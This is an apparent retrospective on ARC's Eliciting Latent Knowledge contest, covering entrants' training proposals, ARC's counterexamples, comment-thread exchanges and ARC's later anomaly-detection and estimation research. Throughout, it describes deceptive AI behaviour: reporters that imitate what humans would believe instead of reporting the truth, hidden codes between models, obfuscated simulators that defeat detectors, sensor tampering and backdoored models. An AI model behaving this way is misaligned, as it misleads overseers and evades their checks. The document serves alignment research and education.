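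| Causal interventions: edit the predictor's state to change one answer, rerun it and check the other answers | Editing a real fact should have believable consequences | The reporter can watch one spot for edits, treat an edit there as an instruction, and describe what a human would expect to follow |
| Detecting human prediction: penalize reporters that another model could adapt to predict people | A human simulator contains a model of human reasoning | Training can find a scrambled human simulator that resists adaptation |
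| Human model as a subroutine: have the predictor pass some of its work to an AI that reasons in human terms | That AI can help only if it receives useful information about the world | The predictor can describe an imaginary computer running a calculation it needs, and the AI will work out the result |

Several of these proposals fail because it is hard to know where the predictor stores a given fact. A builder might give the reporter a small fixed set of activations for each question, so that it cannot choose which ones to read. But a predictor that keeps a growing list of facts might store the same fact in a different place each time, depending on what it recorded first. The reporter must then be free to search, which brings back the original counterexample. Causal interventions have the same problem, because it is hard to edit a single fact cleanly without knowing where it is stored. Showing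 the reporter a random set of activations does not help if nearly every set large enough for an honest answer also contains the few activations that human simulation needs.

For the continuity proposal, ARC considered training the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, but the world itself may not be smooth. A slight change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change its position a few seconds later, for instance if the ball just misses an obstacle instead of hitting it. ARC had found no definition of continuity under which the direct translator was reliably smoother than the human simulator.

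The scrambled human simulator draws on an idea from cryptography called indistinguishability obfuscation, which would scramble a program so thoroughly that, by ARC's account, nobody could adapt it to another purpose except by running it unchanged. Many researchers thought it plausible that such obfuscation was possible, and ARC thought much weaker scrambling would be enough to defeat the proposals it had received. Scrambling makes the simulator more complex, but ARC's assumptions allow the direct translator to be more complex than the simulator by any margin.

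Other entrants looked for better training data. Some proposed training the reporter on answers from a sequence of increasingly careful human judges, hoping it would extend the sequence to the truth. ARC replied that the reporter might instead learn to imitate a judge who was somewhat better than any in the training data but could still miss some tampering. Labeling each answer with its judge's place in the sequence would prevent this, but the reporter could then learn how the data was produced and behave badly when asked for the answer of a judge who had never existed.

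Realistic simulations would let researchers know the right answer in every case. ARC thought building enough of them was too difficult, and that a reporter that was honest in simulation might not stay honest outside it. If an AI produced the simulations, researchers would have to get honest answers out of that AI too. Hiding random parts of the input would not help either, since a human simulator could guess what the hidden parts contained and answer accordingly.

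Rewarding answers that help a human predict later footage fails when a false answer helps more than the true one. Suppose a hidden device makes the camera show the diamond forever. A viewer who wrongly believes the diamond is safe will predict the footage perfectly, while one who knows it is gone may expect to see an empty pedestal. Training many reporters and keeping those whose answers agree also fails if most of them are human simulators, because their answers will tend to agree too.

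### What readers could learn

These posts are good exercises because a reader can stop after each proposal, try to break it, and then compare the result with ARC's answer. The series of proposals about helping a second AI is the most useful for this, since each repair fixes a specific fault and leaves a harder one. It also teaches readers to check both whether information is present and how much computation it takes to use it.

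The exercises can become mechanical, however. In many of its answers, ARC assumes that human simulation is much simpler and faster than direct translation, then describes a modified human simulator that keeps this advantage. A reader who learns this pattern can find counterexamples to many proposals without understanding them well. The posts also don't give practice in judging which failures are likely, a skill researchers need when they have to choose between imperfect methods. Christiano said in ARC's December post that it would be interesting to look for the most probable failures and estimate their chances, but he did not attempt it there.

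ARC also published few examples of success. In the comments on ARC's announcement, one reader asked for a strategy that ARC believed would solve ELK except that it weakened the AI too much. Such an example would have shown newcomers a proposal that survived every other counterexample.

It is much harder to tell who learned anything from these texts. When ARC announced the first-round winners, it said it would release summaries of the proposals and counterexamples after the 15 February deadline. Entrants therefore could not have prepared their entries using the results post, which has the fullest set of worked examples. They had the ELK report, the December post, the announcement and whatever ARC told them directly.

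In the results post, ARC grouped similar entries, restated their ideas and supplied the counterexamples, but it did not publish all the entries. A clear argument in the post may therefore have come from an entrant or from the person who summarized the entry. After ARC raised the objection that a reporter could hide information in ordinary-looking language, one entrant agreed in *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts* that this was the proposal's biggest flaw. The 16 individuals and teams who proposed helping another AI may have learned to think alike by reading the same report, or the idea may come naturally to anyone with a technical background. ARC did not test people before they read the report, so a good entry could equally have come from someone who already reasoned this way.

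## ARC's replies to entrants and what entrants say they learned

Written exchanges are better evidence of learning than finished entries, because readers can compare what someone wrote before and after a reply. ARC answered some entrants in public, and a handful of people described how long they spent on the problem and what they gained.

### How ARC gave feedback

Entrants could get feedback by email, from posted counterexamples or in the comments. The Alignment Research Center's short email replies included "We aren't easily able to understand this proposal at all" and a warning that an idea was unlikely to be on track. An entrant who received one of these knew whether to rewrite or give up, but not necessarily which counterexample had ruled out the proposal.

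ARC publicly posted counterexamples showing what was wrong with proposals, but it did not promise to post one for every idea. The comment threads were the most useful for learning because people could argue back. Entrants also submitted their proposals as Google documents with commenting enabled, so ARC could ask them questions privately.

When the Alignment Research Center published the results, it wrote that it had no doubt made plenty of judging mistakes and had no time to correct them. Some entrants then posted their proposals in the comments to find out what was wrong with them. One had suggested passing messages along a chain of randomly chosen reporters, as in the game of telephone, so that the reporters would struggle to agree on a secret code. This entrant had already guessed that a code might develop anyway, but still wanted "some feedback on where I went wrong".

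### P's fifth proposal

The longest exchange under the results began when P, the anonymous winner of $10,000 in the first round, wrote that ARC had no counterexample to P's fifth proposal, which had received only an honorable mention. Christiano probably wrote ARC's replies, since P mentions following "Paul's notation".

P wanted to train a model that worked in the opposite direction from a reporter, starting from a question and an answer and generating a predictor state to match. To answer a new question, the system would try each possible answer *A* to the question *Q* and pick the one that made the predictor's actual state *z* most probable, using Bayes' rule:

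Pr(*A* | *Q*, *z*) ∝ Pr(*A* | *Q*) × Pr(*z* | *Q*, *A*)

P expected a penalty on computation to favor honesty here. Given the answer "a diamond", an honest generator only has to produce the representation of a diamond, while a dishonest one has to work out every situation in which a person would give that answer, including those with a screen in front of the camera. This extra work doesn't help on the training data, because the answers there are always right.

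ARC replied that it had classed the proposal with those that reward a reporter for helping another AI, an approach that a hidden code can defeat. P objected that the generator was rewarded for matching the true distribution of predictor states, so using a code would only lower its score. ARC conceded that it might have misunderstood, looked at the document again, and argued against the version it thought P meant. In that version, ARC said, the generator could run a model of a human to produce a believable picture of the world, then fill in the rest of the predictor's state at random. ARC offered more feedback if P supplied pseudocode or another precise description.

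P wrote out the steps and pointed out that random filling would score terribly, because the generator had to predict the whole state. ARC answered that the description was still too vague, because the proposal would behave quite differently depending on the kind of generative model. ARC therefore assumed a model that produces the state piece by piece, each depending on the earlier ones. P called this "probably the single worst model you could choose" and said that the first page of the document had specified a variational autoencoder, a network that generates all the pieces together from a compressed code.

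ARC then realized it had been reading P's second submission all along and had not noticed that the fifth was very similar. It agreed that the autoencoder was the most promising version, and said that for the moment it found the approach more promising than those a hidden code could defeat.

It also raised two new difficulties. One was that a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information about the predictor's state, which might take billions of bits to describe, so the generator might gain too little from the answer to use it. ARC set this aside and concentrated on the other, a new counterexample in which the generator at first relies on the answer but stops once it has generated evidence of tampering, because the most likely explanation is then that the human was fooled.

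An invented example shows how this would lead to a false report. Suppose a robber has put up a perfect fake image and taken the diamond. Given the answer "safe", the generator produces a perfect fake image once in 1,000 tries. Given the answer "gone", it does so once in 100,000, because a person looking at a perfect fake would hardly ever say that. Once the fake is up, it ignores the answer and makes the diamond missing 90% of the time:

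Pr(*z* | *Q*, safe) = 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009

Pr(*z* | *Q*, gone) = 0.00001 × 0.9 = 0.000009

The true state is 100 times more probable under the false answer, so the system reports that the diamond is safe unless it had already assigned a high probability to a theft. An honest generator would have kept treating the answer as true, so it would almost never have produced a missing diamond after being given "safe".

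ARC thought a counterexample of this kind would work, but said this was not yet a formal description and that the proposal was somewhat harder to break than a related one in the ELK report. P replied that the human is always right in training, so a generator gains nothing by learning to distrust the answer, and asked ARC for pseudocode. P later withdrew that comment.

This was good instruction because it made P say exactly what the model was, what it had to predict and how its parts were represented, and each clarification answered an objection. It also exposed a weakness in the judging. ARC had confused two entries by the same person, and the mistake surfaced only because P kept arguing. A less confident entrant would probably have accepted the first counterexample and learned something false about the proposal.

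Another dispute in the comments on the results concerned ARC's scrambled human simulator. A commenter cited measurements from 2017 in which scrambling a function that checks whether 32 inputs are all true took 23.5 minutes and produced 11.6 gigabytes. The commenter argued that a scrambled simulator would therefore need more computing resources than an honest translator. ARC answered that scrambling only multiplies the simulator's needs by a fixed factor, so the scrambled simulator would still need less than the translator if the original gap between them were large enough. For example, if scrambling multiplied the simulator's needs by a million, but translation needed a billion times as much as unscrambled simulation, the scrambled simulator would need a thousandth of the translator's resources.

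The commenter accepted this as a counterexample under the contest's rules but still expected that researchers could interpret such a network in practice. The commenter evidently understood the worst-case standard and could apply it without agreeing with it.

### Thomas and the search for outliers

An entrant who signed as Thomas left comments over about a month that come closest to a record of someone learning. Thomas claimed no qualifications in AI safety and had found the contest through Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about the field. Thomas expected the entry to fail, but posted an argument in February and asked others to find the errors.

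Thomas argued that the parts of a predictor's state are so closely correlated that many different reporters would fit the training data, and nobody could tell which one training had produced. Part of the argument relied on a mistaken claim about how information passes through a network, which another entrant, P, corrected. Thomas then reduced the argument to the starting point of the ELK problem, that nobody can know what a black-box reporter has learned, and noticed that this had been "in the opening text all along".

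In March comments on the prize results, Thomas asked about training many reporters and picking out the honest one afterwards. ARC replied that it would more or less consider the problem solved if a person could look at two reporters and tell which was the direct translator. Its counterexample was that the person might not think of a clever way to tell. Another commenter added that any precise way of recognizing an honest reporter could also serve as a regularizer during training, so choosing afterwards was not really a separate approach. A third commenter saw one advantage in choosing afterwards, because feedback during training might reward deception.

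Thomas then described the entry's method, which was to feed random inputs to many reporters and look for a small group that behaved differently from the rest. The ELK report had suggested that training would produce direct translators less often than human simulators, so the outliers should be more likely to be honest. ARC answered that there are exponentially many ways to modify a human simulator so that it behaves differently outside the training data, each more likely than the direct translator, so nearly all the outliers would be other simulators.

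Thomas realized that a single sign of honesty would provide almost no evidence. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ simulators for every direct translator, and a test eliminates half the simulators while always keeping the translator. One test leaves 2⁹⁹ simulators. Thomas had only one such test, and it would take about 100 independent ones to bring the odds to even.

Thomas clearly used the counterexample to understand why their own idea failed. Thomas also concluded more broadly that nothing could work without prior assumptions about the model's structure, whatever the training method or regularizer. ARC's reply showed only that the search for outliers fails. Someone might still find a regularizer that favors the direct translator for a different reason.

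### Questions under the announcement

One reader emailed ARC two rough proposals, and ARC replied that existing counterexamples probably covered them. The reader then posted both under the announcement so that ARC could explain why. The first proposal rewarded the predictor for using concepts that people share, and ARC objected that this might make its predictions worse. The reader asked why the same objection did not rule out every other regularizer, since they all push an AI away from whatever is fastest and simplest.

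ARC's answer to the reader depended on whether a proposal changed the reporter or the predictor. ARC imagined that training the reporter might take about 10% as much computation as training the predictor. If the predictor takes 100 units and the reporter 10, doubling the reporter's computation raises the total from 110 to 120, or about 9%. Restricting the predictor's concepts, however, could make the whole system less capable. The answer made explicit a rule that was easy to miss, that entrants could change the reporter however they liked but should leave the predictor's training alone.

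The second proposal asked the AI to build a much smaller model that would do the same job, in the hope that a small model could not imitate a human. The person answering was unsure about this one and said they might come back to it, which suggests that it could be easier to say existing counterexamples covered an idea than to explain why.

Someone else introduced a "stupid proposal", a version of training on a series of better and better human judges that punished the reporter whenever it deceived one of them. It met the usual objection that the reporter might imitate the best judge. The proposer asked how it could do that when it had only met weak ones. The person replying suggested imagining that training draws programs at random from a giant barrel and keeps the first one that performs perfectly. The barrel might contain an imitator of the best judge, and the builder had to show that training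 would not pick it. For a newcomer, this may be the most useful explanation of the worst-case standard in the discussion, because it shows why "the model never saw that" is not a sufficient defense.

One newcomer, who did not get that far, proposed attaching a chip to the diamond that would send out a signed, time-stamped signal. Another reader replied that a thief could detach the chip or, if it was stuck on too firmly, slice off that piece of the diamond and take the rest. The newcomer then suggested more chips and more fragile ones, still hoping that enough engineering would cover the remaining cases. The reader had shown that the design failed but had not conveyed why ARC wanted a solution that did not depend on better sensors.

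ARC and Cotra could also use these threads to see how well readers understood their report. One reader summarized nine of the report's strategies and their counterexamples in plain language and asked for corrections. Others reported apparent errors in the text. The discussion passed a hundred comments while ARC's two researchers were also reading entries.

### Hours and results

Karnofsky had asked readers to say how much time they spent, how far they got and what it was like, so most of the personal accounts are in the comments on *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*. Some people wrote theirs before they had finished.

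| Person and background | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky, with almost no formal technical education | 20 to 30 hours | Proposals that would have won $15,000 |
| Manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, with some machine learning experience | About a week | A strategy that survived some of the report's counterexamples but not a very similar new one |
| Researcher with a background in computer science, machine learning and alignment | About 5 hours of reading, then 1 hour | A proposal and a counterexample to it |
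| Software engineer of 15 years, with little machine learning | 8 hours, with about 20 planned | Understood much of the report but had no proposal yet |
| Machine learning engineer of about 7 years | 2 hours | Two strategies, held back for fear of wasting ARC's time |
| Reader who gave no background | Not stated | Followed Karnofsky's essay but found the detailed counterexamples overwhelming |

Karnofsky's account is the most detailed. After 10 to 15 hours he did not think he was clearly on course for a prize, but he believed he understood why the problem was hard. He then spent another 10 to 15 hours and produced the ineligible proposals. He did much of the thinking on walks, and it felt like leisure. He was not excited about the ideas as research, but felt he had met his goal of understanding the report well enough to "nitpick it".

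His case shows that a lack of progress after a first attempt can mean little. It is weaker evidence of what an ordinary beginner could do, because Karnofsky sat on ARC's board, had discussed AI safety with Christiano for years and had questioned the authors about a draft. One of his questions revealed that the authors had assumed readers would see why some basic steps failed, and they changed the text.

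The manager was probably Ben West, whose forum profile lists a past job at the Centre for Effective Altruism. He took a week off work in January and thought the first three days or so were a good use of his time, but was unsure about the last one or two. By then he had learned most of what he wanted to know about being a junior safety researcher. Before starting, he would have given himself about a one-in-three chance of getting as far as he did.

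He also became more optimistic that people could solve the alignment problem, though he attributed this partly to having just read some very pessimistic arguments. He could have become more optimistic without understanding the problem any better. In a later forum discussion, someone who was evidently the same person asked whether a week on ELK had made his work on the forum more effective. One person replied that they expected pretty good effects but couldn't guarantee them. Another guessed the benefit would be small but add up over several years, and recommended spending half the week on ELK and the other half asking people whether and why ELK mattered.

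The researcher who needed an hour had used a lot of prior knowledge to understand the report, but felt they had needed little to write the proposal. They had not checked the proposal against all the counterexamples, and Christiano later helped make it clearer. For this person, the contest tested existing skill more than it taught anything new. The software engineer is a better example of the outsiders ARC hoped to reach. The engineer felt for the first time that they might be able to contribute to alignment, and thought refreshing their machine learning knowledge would be worthwhile in itself.

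The reader who found the counterexamples overwhelming could not tell whether they were unsuited to the work or needed to try harder. They suggested a Zoom class, a couple of hours long, where people could ask questions as they went. Another commenter suggested online discussion groups and possibly a paid tutor. The contest helped people who could already put their confusion into a written question, which this reader could not yet do.

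After the first round, a less successful entrant commented under the Alignment Research Center's list of winners that they had spent a lot of time in "blind alleys" and had learned a few basics of modern machine learning. They said the time in blind alleys might or might not reflect their fitness for the field. The prizes also encouraged people to continue. One recipient, who had been on LessWrong for about a month, wrote that the award made them want to try harder.

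Entrants learned from each other's comments too. David Dalrymple, who had received $5,000 for an early proposal, estimated that he would have been half as likely to think of it without reading a comment by Scott Viteri. He suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the prize, using the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri adds nothing if he comes first, and raises the chance of the idea from 50% to 100% if he comes second:

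½ × 0 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.25

That came to $1,250, and Dalrymple believed ARC had paid it.

### A participant's review from Berkeley

The fullest retrospective is a review of the ELK report by a participant who had moved to Berkeley shortly before the contest. They were a former doctoral student in clinical psychology at the University of Pennsylvania, and ELK was one of their first encounters with AI safety. They got most of the value from seeing the builder and breaker method in use. Having to explain why a training strategy might produce a human simulator also helped them better understand why alignment is difficult.

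The reviewer describes weekend retreats devoted to ELK and people trading strategies over lunch and dinner, a social side of the contest that ARC's posts do not show. The reviewer says ELK was one of the main topics of conversation in January and February 2022. Many junior researchers used the contest to find out for the first time whether theoretical work suited them. The reviewer met collaborators through the contest and spent more time thinking about alignment than they otherwise would have.

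They guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500. The lower figure is almost certainly correct. If entrants averaged 1.2 proposals each throughout, as they did in the first round, about 164 people submitted the 197 proposals, not counting anyone who read the report but never entered. The higher figure is harder to check because it depends on how much reading or conversation counts as engagement.

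The reviewer also invited a friend, Tamera Lanham, to come to Berkeley and work on ELK. Lanham met people in the AI safety community, moved to Berkeley to build her technical skills and became a research resident at Anthropic. According to Forethought's undated profile, *Tamera Lanham*, she has a degree in biochemistry and worked on Anthropic's alignment team, where she studied whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. She then joined Forethought, a research organization, as a visiting scholar.

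The reviewer's best guess was that the invitation had sped her up considerably, but the reviewer did not claim that she would never have entered the field otherwise. According to the introduction to an interview with her, she began thinking about how to use models' written reasoning while applying to SERI MATS, a mentoring program for alignment researchers. ELK may have brought her to Berkeley earlier, but the research she became known for seems not to have come from it. Her story still matters in judging the contest's value, because she would not appear on a list of winners.

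The reviewer's first complaint was that the report lacked context. People around them wanted to know whether ELK was the whole alignment problem and what would remain if someone solved it. Some also asked how anyone would safely get a superhuman predictor, or whether the reporter would have to be superhuman and therefore dangerous too. Christiano answered some of these questions in comments after the report came out, but the reviewer thought the report itself should have covered them, given how strongly it influenced a new group of researchers. The reviewer also wanted a stronger argument for the worst-case standard.

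The other main complaint was that the report was long and dense and introduced a lot of new vocabulary. The reviewer asked for more real-world examples and a glossary. Karnofsky had warned entrants that most of them would spend over half their time trying to understand the rules. Some of that time was useful practice in reading a hard argument, but entrants probably spent the rest working out terms that the report could have explained better.

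### Thinking alike

The reviewer sympathized with people who worried that ELK had reduced independent thinking about alignment. The Alignment Research Center had seen something similar in the entries and admitted it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. The shared report and the amount of discussion in Berkeley may both have contributed to the convergence.

Whether it matters depends on what the conversations produced. Suppose 100 people each have an independent 1% chance of finding a valuable approach that everyone else has missed. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If they form 20 groups of five, and the members of each group share their assumptions so completely that the group has only one person's 1% chance, the chance that at least one group succeeds falls to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. To get back to 63%, each group would need about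 a 5% chance, which is roughly the chance that at least one of five people working separately would succeed.

Sometimes they may do better, as Viteri's comment to Dalrymple suggests. A second reviewer of the ELK report thought it was one of the most important posts of 2021 for the growth of the AI safety community. The reviewer liked that so many people had worked on the same thing at once, and that they had experienced how quickly or slowly progress comes. A shared problem helps beginners because other people can spot their mistakes. But concentrating on one problem is a bigger drawback for a field that has few established approaches and needs some of its newcomers to look elsewhere.

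A more critical participant argued that the problem was unsolvable as stated, because an arbitrary AI could always hide a secret that its trainers had no access to. The participant then asked other forum readers how to tell whether their work was even coherent enough to be wrong. After detailed criticism, they accepted that they had assumed context their readers did not share, but kept their main conclusion. They also reasonably came to see ARC's lack of substantive feedback as at most a weak signal, given the hundreds of submissions it had to handle. Their lessons about presenting an argument therefore came from other forum readers rather than from ARC.

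### Testing what people learned

These accounts are good evidence that the contest could teach people something, but they can't reliably show how often it did. The commenters were interested and confident enough to write, often under an essay urging people to take part. Anyone who gave up after an hour had little reason to comment. Some commenters may also have wanted to work with ARC or its friends, which would discourage harsh criticism, although several were frank about wasted days and failed ideas.

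Specific admissions deserve more trust than general praise. Thomas's comments show an argument changing in response to an objection, and the manager could name the day the benefits stopped. A claim to understand alignment better is weaker evidence, because people can feel they have understood a difficult text without being able to use it. The public exchanges partly avoid this problem, but they over-represent people who were willing to argue with ARC publicly.

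To measure learning, ARC would have needed to test people before they read the report and again after the contest. It could have asked them for a counterexample to each of several unfamiliar training strategies, using different but equally hard strategies in the second test. Graders would have had to score the answers without knowing which test they came from. A third test some months later would have shown whether the skill lasted.

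A comparison group would have been just as important, since anyone could learn the method from the report alone. ARC could have given everyone the report and chosen at random who also received feedback on a proposal. Suppose 30% of those with only the report could break a new strategy afterwards, compared with 50% of those who also had feedback. With 50 people in each group, the standard error of that 20-point difference would be about 10 points, so ARC could only just have distinguished the effect from chance. ARC probably had enough entrants for this, but two researchers who were also judging the contest would have struggled to run the study.

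ARC could have run a simpler test of whether its replies helped entrants improve. Some entrants sent ARC an outline, received a verdict and then submitted a full proposal. Someone who had not seen the verdicts could have graded the outlines and final versions in random order. ARC could then have compared the improvement with that of entrants who received no reply between versions. But without random assignment, the entrants who asked for feedback might have been the ones who would have improved anyway.

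## What the contest added to ARC's research

The number and quality of the entries surprised the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC wrote in its results post that most submissions explored approaches it had also considered, but several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. ARC also wrote that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

ARC did not say which ideas were new, so outsiders can't tell whether they were small refinements or something more. The best public candidate is P's fifth proposal, but ARC called it promising only compared with approaches it had already broken, and sketched a counterexample in the same reply.

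ARC reserved the $50,000 prize for ideas it had not considered, and no award exceeded $20,000, which implies that ARC saw no entry that was both new and promising enough. Some entrants may still have had good ideas that were not new to ARC. The ELK report had already named ARC's favorite approach, examining why a model's predictions are consistent. An entrant who developed that approach well could have won something, but probably not $50,000, even though ARC spent most of 2022 on it.

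### What the overlap told ARC

When the contest opened, ARC believed it had explored only a small fraction of the possible training strategies. If so, the 197 proposals should have included many it had missed. Perhaps ARC had explored more of the strategies than it thought, or perhaps the entrants all explored the same subset. The second explanation must be at least partly right, because entrants had learned ARC's strategies and objections from a report before they began.

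The overlap is better evidence about obvious ideas than about unusual ones. In a hypothetical case where each proposal had an independent 1-in-50 chance of containing a particular breakthrough, the chance that all 197 would miss it is 0.98¹⁹⁷, or about 2%. If the chance per proposal were 1 in 1,000, all of them would miss it about 82% of the time. ARC could take the results as a sign that it was not overlooking an easy solution, but they gave little evidence about whether an unusual one existed. Since the entries were not independent, even the evidence against an easy solution is weaker than the calculation suggests.

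ARC openly drew this kind of conclusion from a smaller contest in 2023, which asked for solutions to two mathematical problems about filling in missing entries of a matrix. ARC received no complete solution and paid three awards of $500 for useful partial work. It wrote in *Matrix completion prize results* (2023) that the main lesson was that the problems were hard and that it was probably not overlooking a simple solution. The prizes totaled $1,500, compared with $274,000 for the ELK contest, which also had other aims.

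### Xu's forecast and the worst-case dispute

In the comments on the ELK results, a reader asked whether ARC currently thought that the problem was probably unsolvable, that ARC was making rapid progress, or that relaxing some requirement would avoid the problem. Xu chose rapid progress and put the chance of a full worst-case solution at about one in three. Nine months of work had mostly ruled out solving the problem with a simple trick but had not revealed anything like a core obstruction, and ARC still had several approaches to try.

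Those nine months began well before the contest, and Xu cited no entry as a reason for hope or doubt, so the forecast is weak evidence of what the contest contributed.

Xu also wrote that ARC was unlikely to relax the problem until it found a counterexample that looked like a fundamental reason the original could not be solved. The commenter who thought the worst-case standard shut out the most promising directions replied that researchers already had such a reason, because no method can work without assuming some structure in the model.

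Xu defended ARC's position in the comment, explaining that ARC was working from core intuitions about why a solution ought to exist and would probably continue until something showed them to be flawed or until it had worked for a long time without tangible progress. This was a reasonable policy for two people pursuing a long shot. But a problem can be unsolvable without any clear sign that it is, and "a long time" is too vague for researchers to know when to stop.

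### The approach ARC chose

By November 2022, ARC had moved almost entirely to the favorite approach from its own report. Christiano described the new version in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). In the vault's training cases, the diamond appears on camera because light reflects off an object that stays in place. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but this explanation no longer applies. Researchers could therefore find the normal explanation for a prediction and check whether it covers each new case, without having to understand the robber's trick or train a reporter to describe it.

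In practice the diamond will appear safe for many reasons, and some tampering may get into the training data. ARC proposed setting an allowance larger than the likely share of tampering. The invented figures below illustrate an allowance of 1%.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share if thefts are common | Share if thefts are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | 99.1% |
| The vault stops a thief | 9.5% | 0.4% |
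| Someone tampers with the sensors | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The detector checks a new case against every set of reasons that together explain at least 99% of the training cases, and flags the case if any set fails to explain it. When thefts are common, the top two reasons, which don't include tampering, explain 99.5% of the training cases, so the detector flags a case of tampering. It accepts a case where the vault stops a thief, because no set reaches 99% without that reason.

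When thefts are rare, the most common reason the diamond appears safe is enough to explain the sensor readings. The detector then flags a successful defense of the diamond as well as an attack on the cameras. ARC considered this a severe problem, since people want a capable AI to find new ways of protecting things. It hoped to solve it by comparing two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, and tracing both readings back to their nearest shared cause. That cause is the diamond being safe if the defense succeeded, but something else if there was tampering.

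The plan also needed a precise definition of an explanation, which ARC did not have. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) looked for one in the way mathematicians estimate things they can't prove. Near 10,000, roughly one number in ten is prime. If whether *x* is prime is independent of whether *x* + 2 is prime, both should be prime for about one *x* in 100. The same reasoning about *x* and *x* + 1 fails once someone notices that one of the two must be even, and so not prime.

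Christiano and his co-authors wanted a program that would make such estimates and revise them when given new arguments. These arguments might explain why a neural network makes a prediction. For example, they could distinguish a model that predicts a smiling person in the room from one that predicts someone will make the camera show a smiling face.

The paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have, and Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that had them all. ARC was still using the builder and breaker method, now on a problem in mathematics, and it published cases in which its own attempts failed. In one, a simple method that ignores unknown correlations estimates a variance at −2.2, although a variance can never be negative and a better guess would be about 1.

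Neither the anomaly detection post nor the paper acknowledges a contribution from the contest. The paper has no acknowledgments between its conclusion and its 24 references, none of which is a contest entry. The post describes joint work with Xu and mentions related research by other groups, such as Redwood Research, but credits no entrant. The entries may still have helped indirectly, for instance by making ARC more confident that the alternatives would fail. But ARC had described its chosen approach before the contest began, so the central idea did not come from the entries.

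In its 2023 hiring post, ARC still described ELK as its theory team's high-level agenda and said it had spent most of the past year or so formalizing heuristic reasoning. That work had progressed to concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and ARC needed people with a strong theoretical background more than it had in its previous hiring round. Inventing training strategies, which contest entrants had practiced, was now a smaller part of the work.

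### Entries and experiments outside ARC

Some entries were useful to readers as posts. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar published theirs, and another entrant wrote a blog post about an honorable-mention proposal to train the reporter so that a second model could not detect a simulation of a human inside it. Publication let others criticize these entries, but it does not show that anyone built on them. A LessWrong curator, recommending later work by ARC, guessed that the previous year's challenge had taken hundreds of hours and perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars. The curator knew of no new solution that anyone had judged incredibly promising.

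The curator was not a judge and may have missed something, but their assessment matches ARC's own and is consistent with the lack of credit to entrants in ARC's later work.

Experimenters have drawn more on the ELK report than on the contest. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, credits the report by Christiano and colleagues with identifying the problem and does not mention the contest on its project page. Its experiments build on contrast-consistent search, a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that looks inside a model for a signal that has opposite values for a statement and its negation.

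The problem as ARC posed it is difficult to test. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) says ELK made sense philosophically but describes trouble turning it into concrete experiments on current models. ARC had recognized a similar difficulty in 2022, when it advised experimenters to study anomaly detection because existing models posed hard cases of anomaly detection but not of ELK. One suggested test was to train a model with a hidden backdoor, which makes it behave differently on certain inputs, and see whether a detector could recognize those inputs from what happened inside the model.

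EleutherAI later tested detectors of this general kind in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. The detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none did so on all of them. The introduction credits the idea to Christiano's 2022 work rather than to any entrant.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used much the same reward as the most common type of contest proposal, but this is weak evidence that the contest influenced them. ARC had already considered the approach, and many entrants thought of it, so later researchers could easily have thought of it too.

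### The problem in late 2026

ARC's recent research is less closely related to the contest. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) discusses how to estimate the chance of failures too rare to appear in random tests. One example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, so ARC wants to estimate the risk from the model's internal workings.

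Michael Winer of ARC, writing in a personal capacity, explained the principle behind much of this work in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). ARC conjectures that, for any type of network, estimating a network's behavior from its structure can work at least as well as running it on sample inputs, on average over random networks of that type. The estimate must not assume that unexamined behavior resembles examined behavior.

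Winer illustrated the difference with the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, each of which has either an even or an odd number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 600 with an even count and 400 with an odd count. Sampling would suggest that even counts lead by 20 percentage points overall. ARC's kind of estimate starts from an assumed tie and changes it only for the numbers checked, which gives a lead of 200 ÷ 2³⁰, or about 0.00002 percentage points. If the remaining numbers also have a bias, the estimate will include it only once someone finds the reason for it.

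ARC has made progress on this problem. Eric Neyman, a co-author of the 2022 paper, wrote that ARC's conceptual and theoretical work advanced in 2025 at the fastest pace Neyman had seen since first interning there in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) estimates the average output of a simple type of neural network without running it. For wide networks, these estimates were more accurate than sampling, both in theory and practice. ARC then opened a contest to improve its algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes planned for the later rounds. The task has a numerical answer, so entries are much easier to compare than proposals for ELK.

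But these networks have random weights and have not learned anything. Trained networks are harder, partly because training could in theory produce a scrambled program that nobody can understand by examining it. In 2022, ARC used such scrambling to defeat contest entries that tried to detect a human simulator. In 2026, Winer gave this possibility as a reason to watch a network throughout training and record new structure as it forms.

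This partly supports the commenter's criticism of the worst-case standard. ARC now expects to need information that it may not be able to get from the finished network. But it hopes to get that information from the training process, so it does not have to assume that every model will have a convenient structure. It is not yet known whether this will work, and Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand even one non-trivial example of using structure to improve estimates.

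Anomaly detection, the part of the plan closest to ELK, has become optional. Winer described it as mostly a low priority and could not explain how it would work. Winer added that nobody had turned the hope behind it into a precise mathematical conjecture. Some colleagues remained optimistic.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. This estimate covers a broader research program and includes a deadline, so it is not directly comparable with his 50% in 2021 or Xu's one in three in 2022. Christiano thought it very likely that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding explanations for neural networks would be about as manageable as training them. He also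 saw a significant chance that, if the approach fails, ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months.

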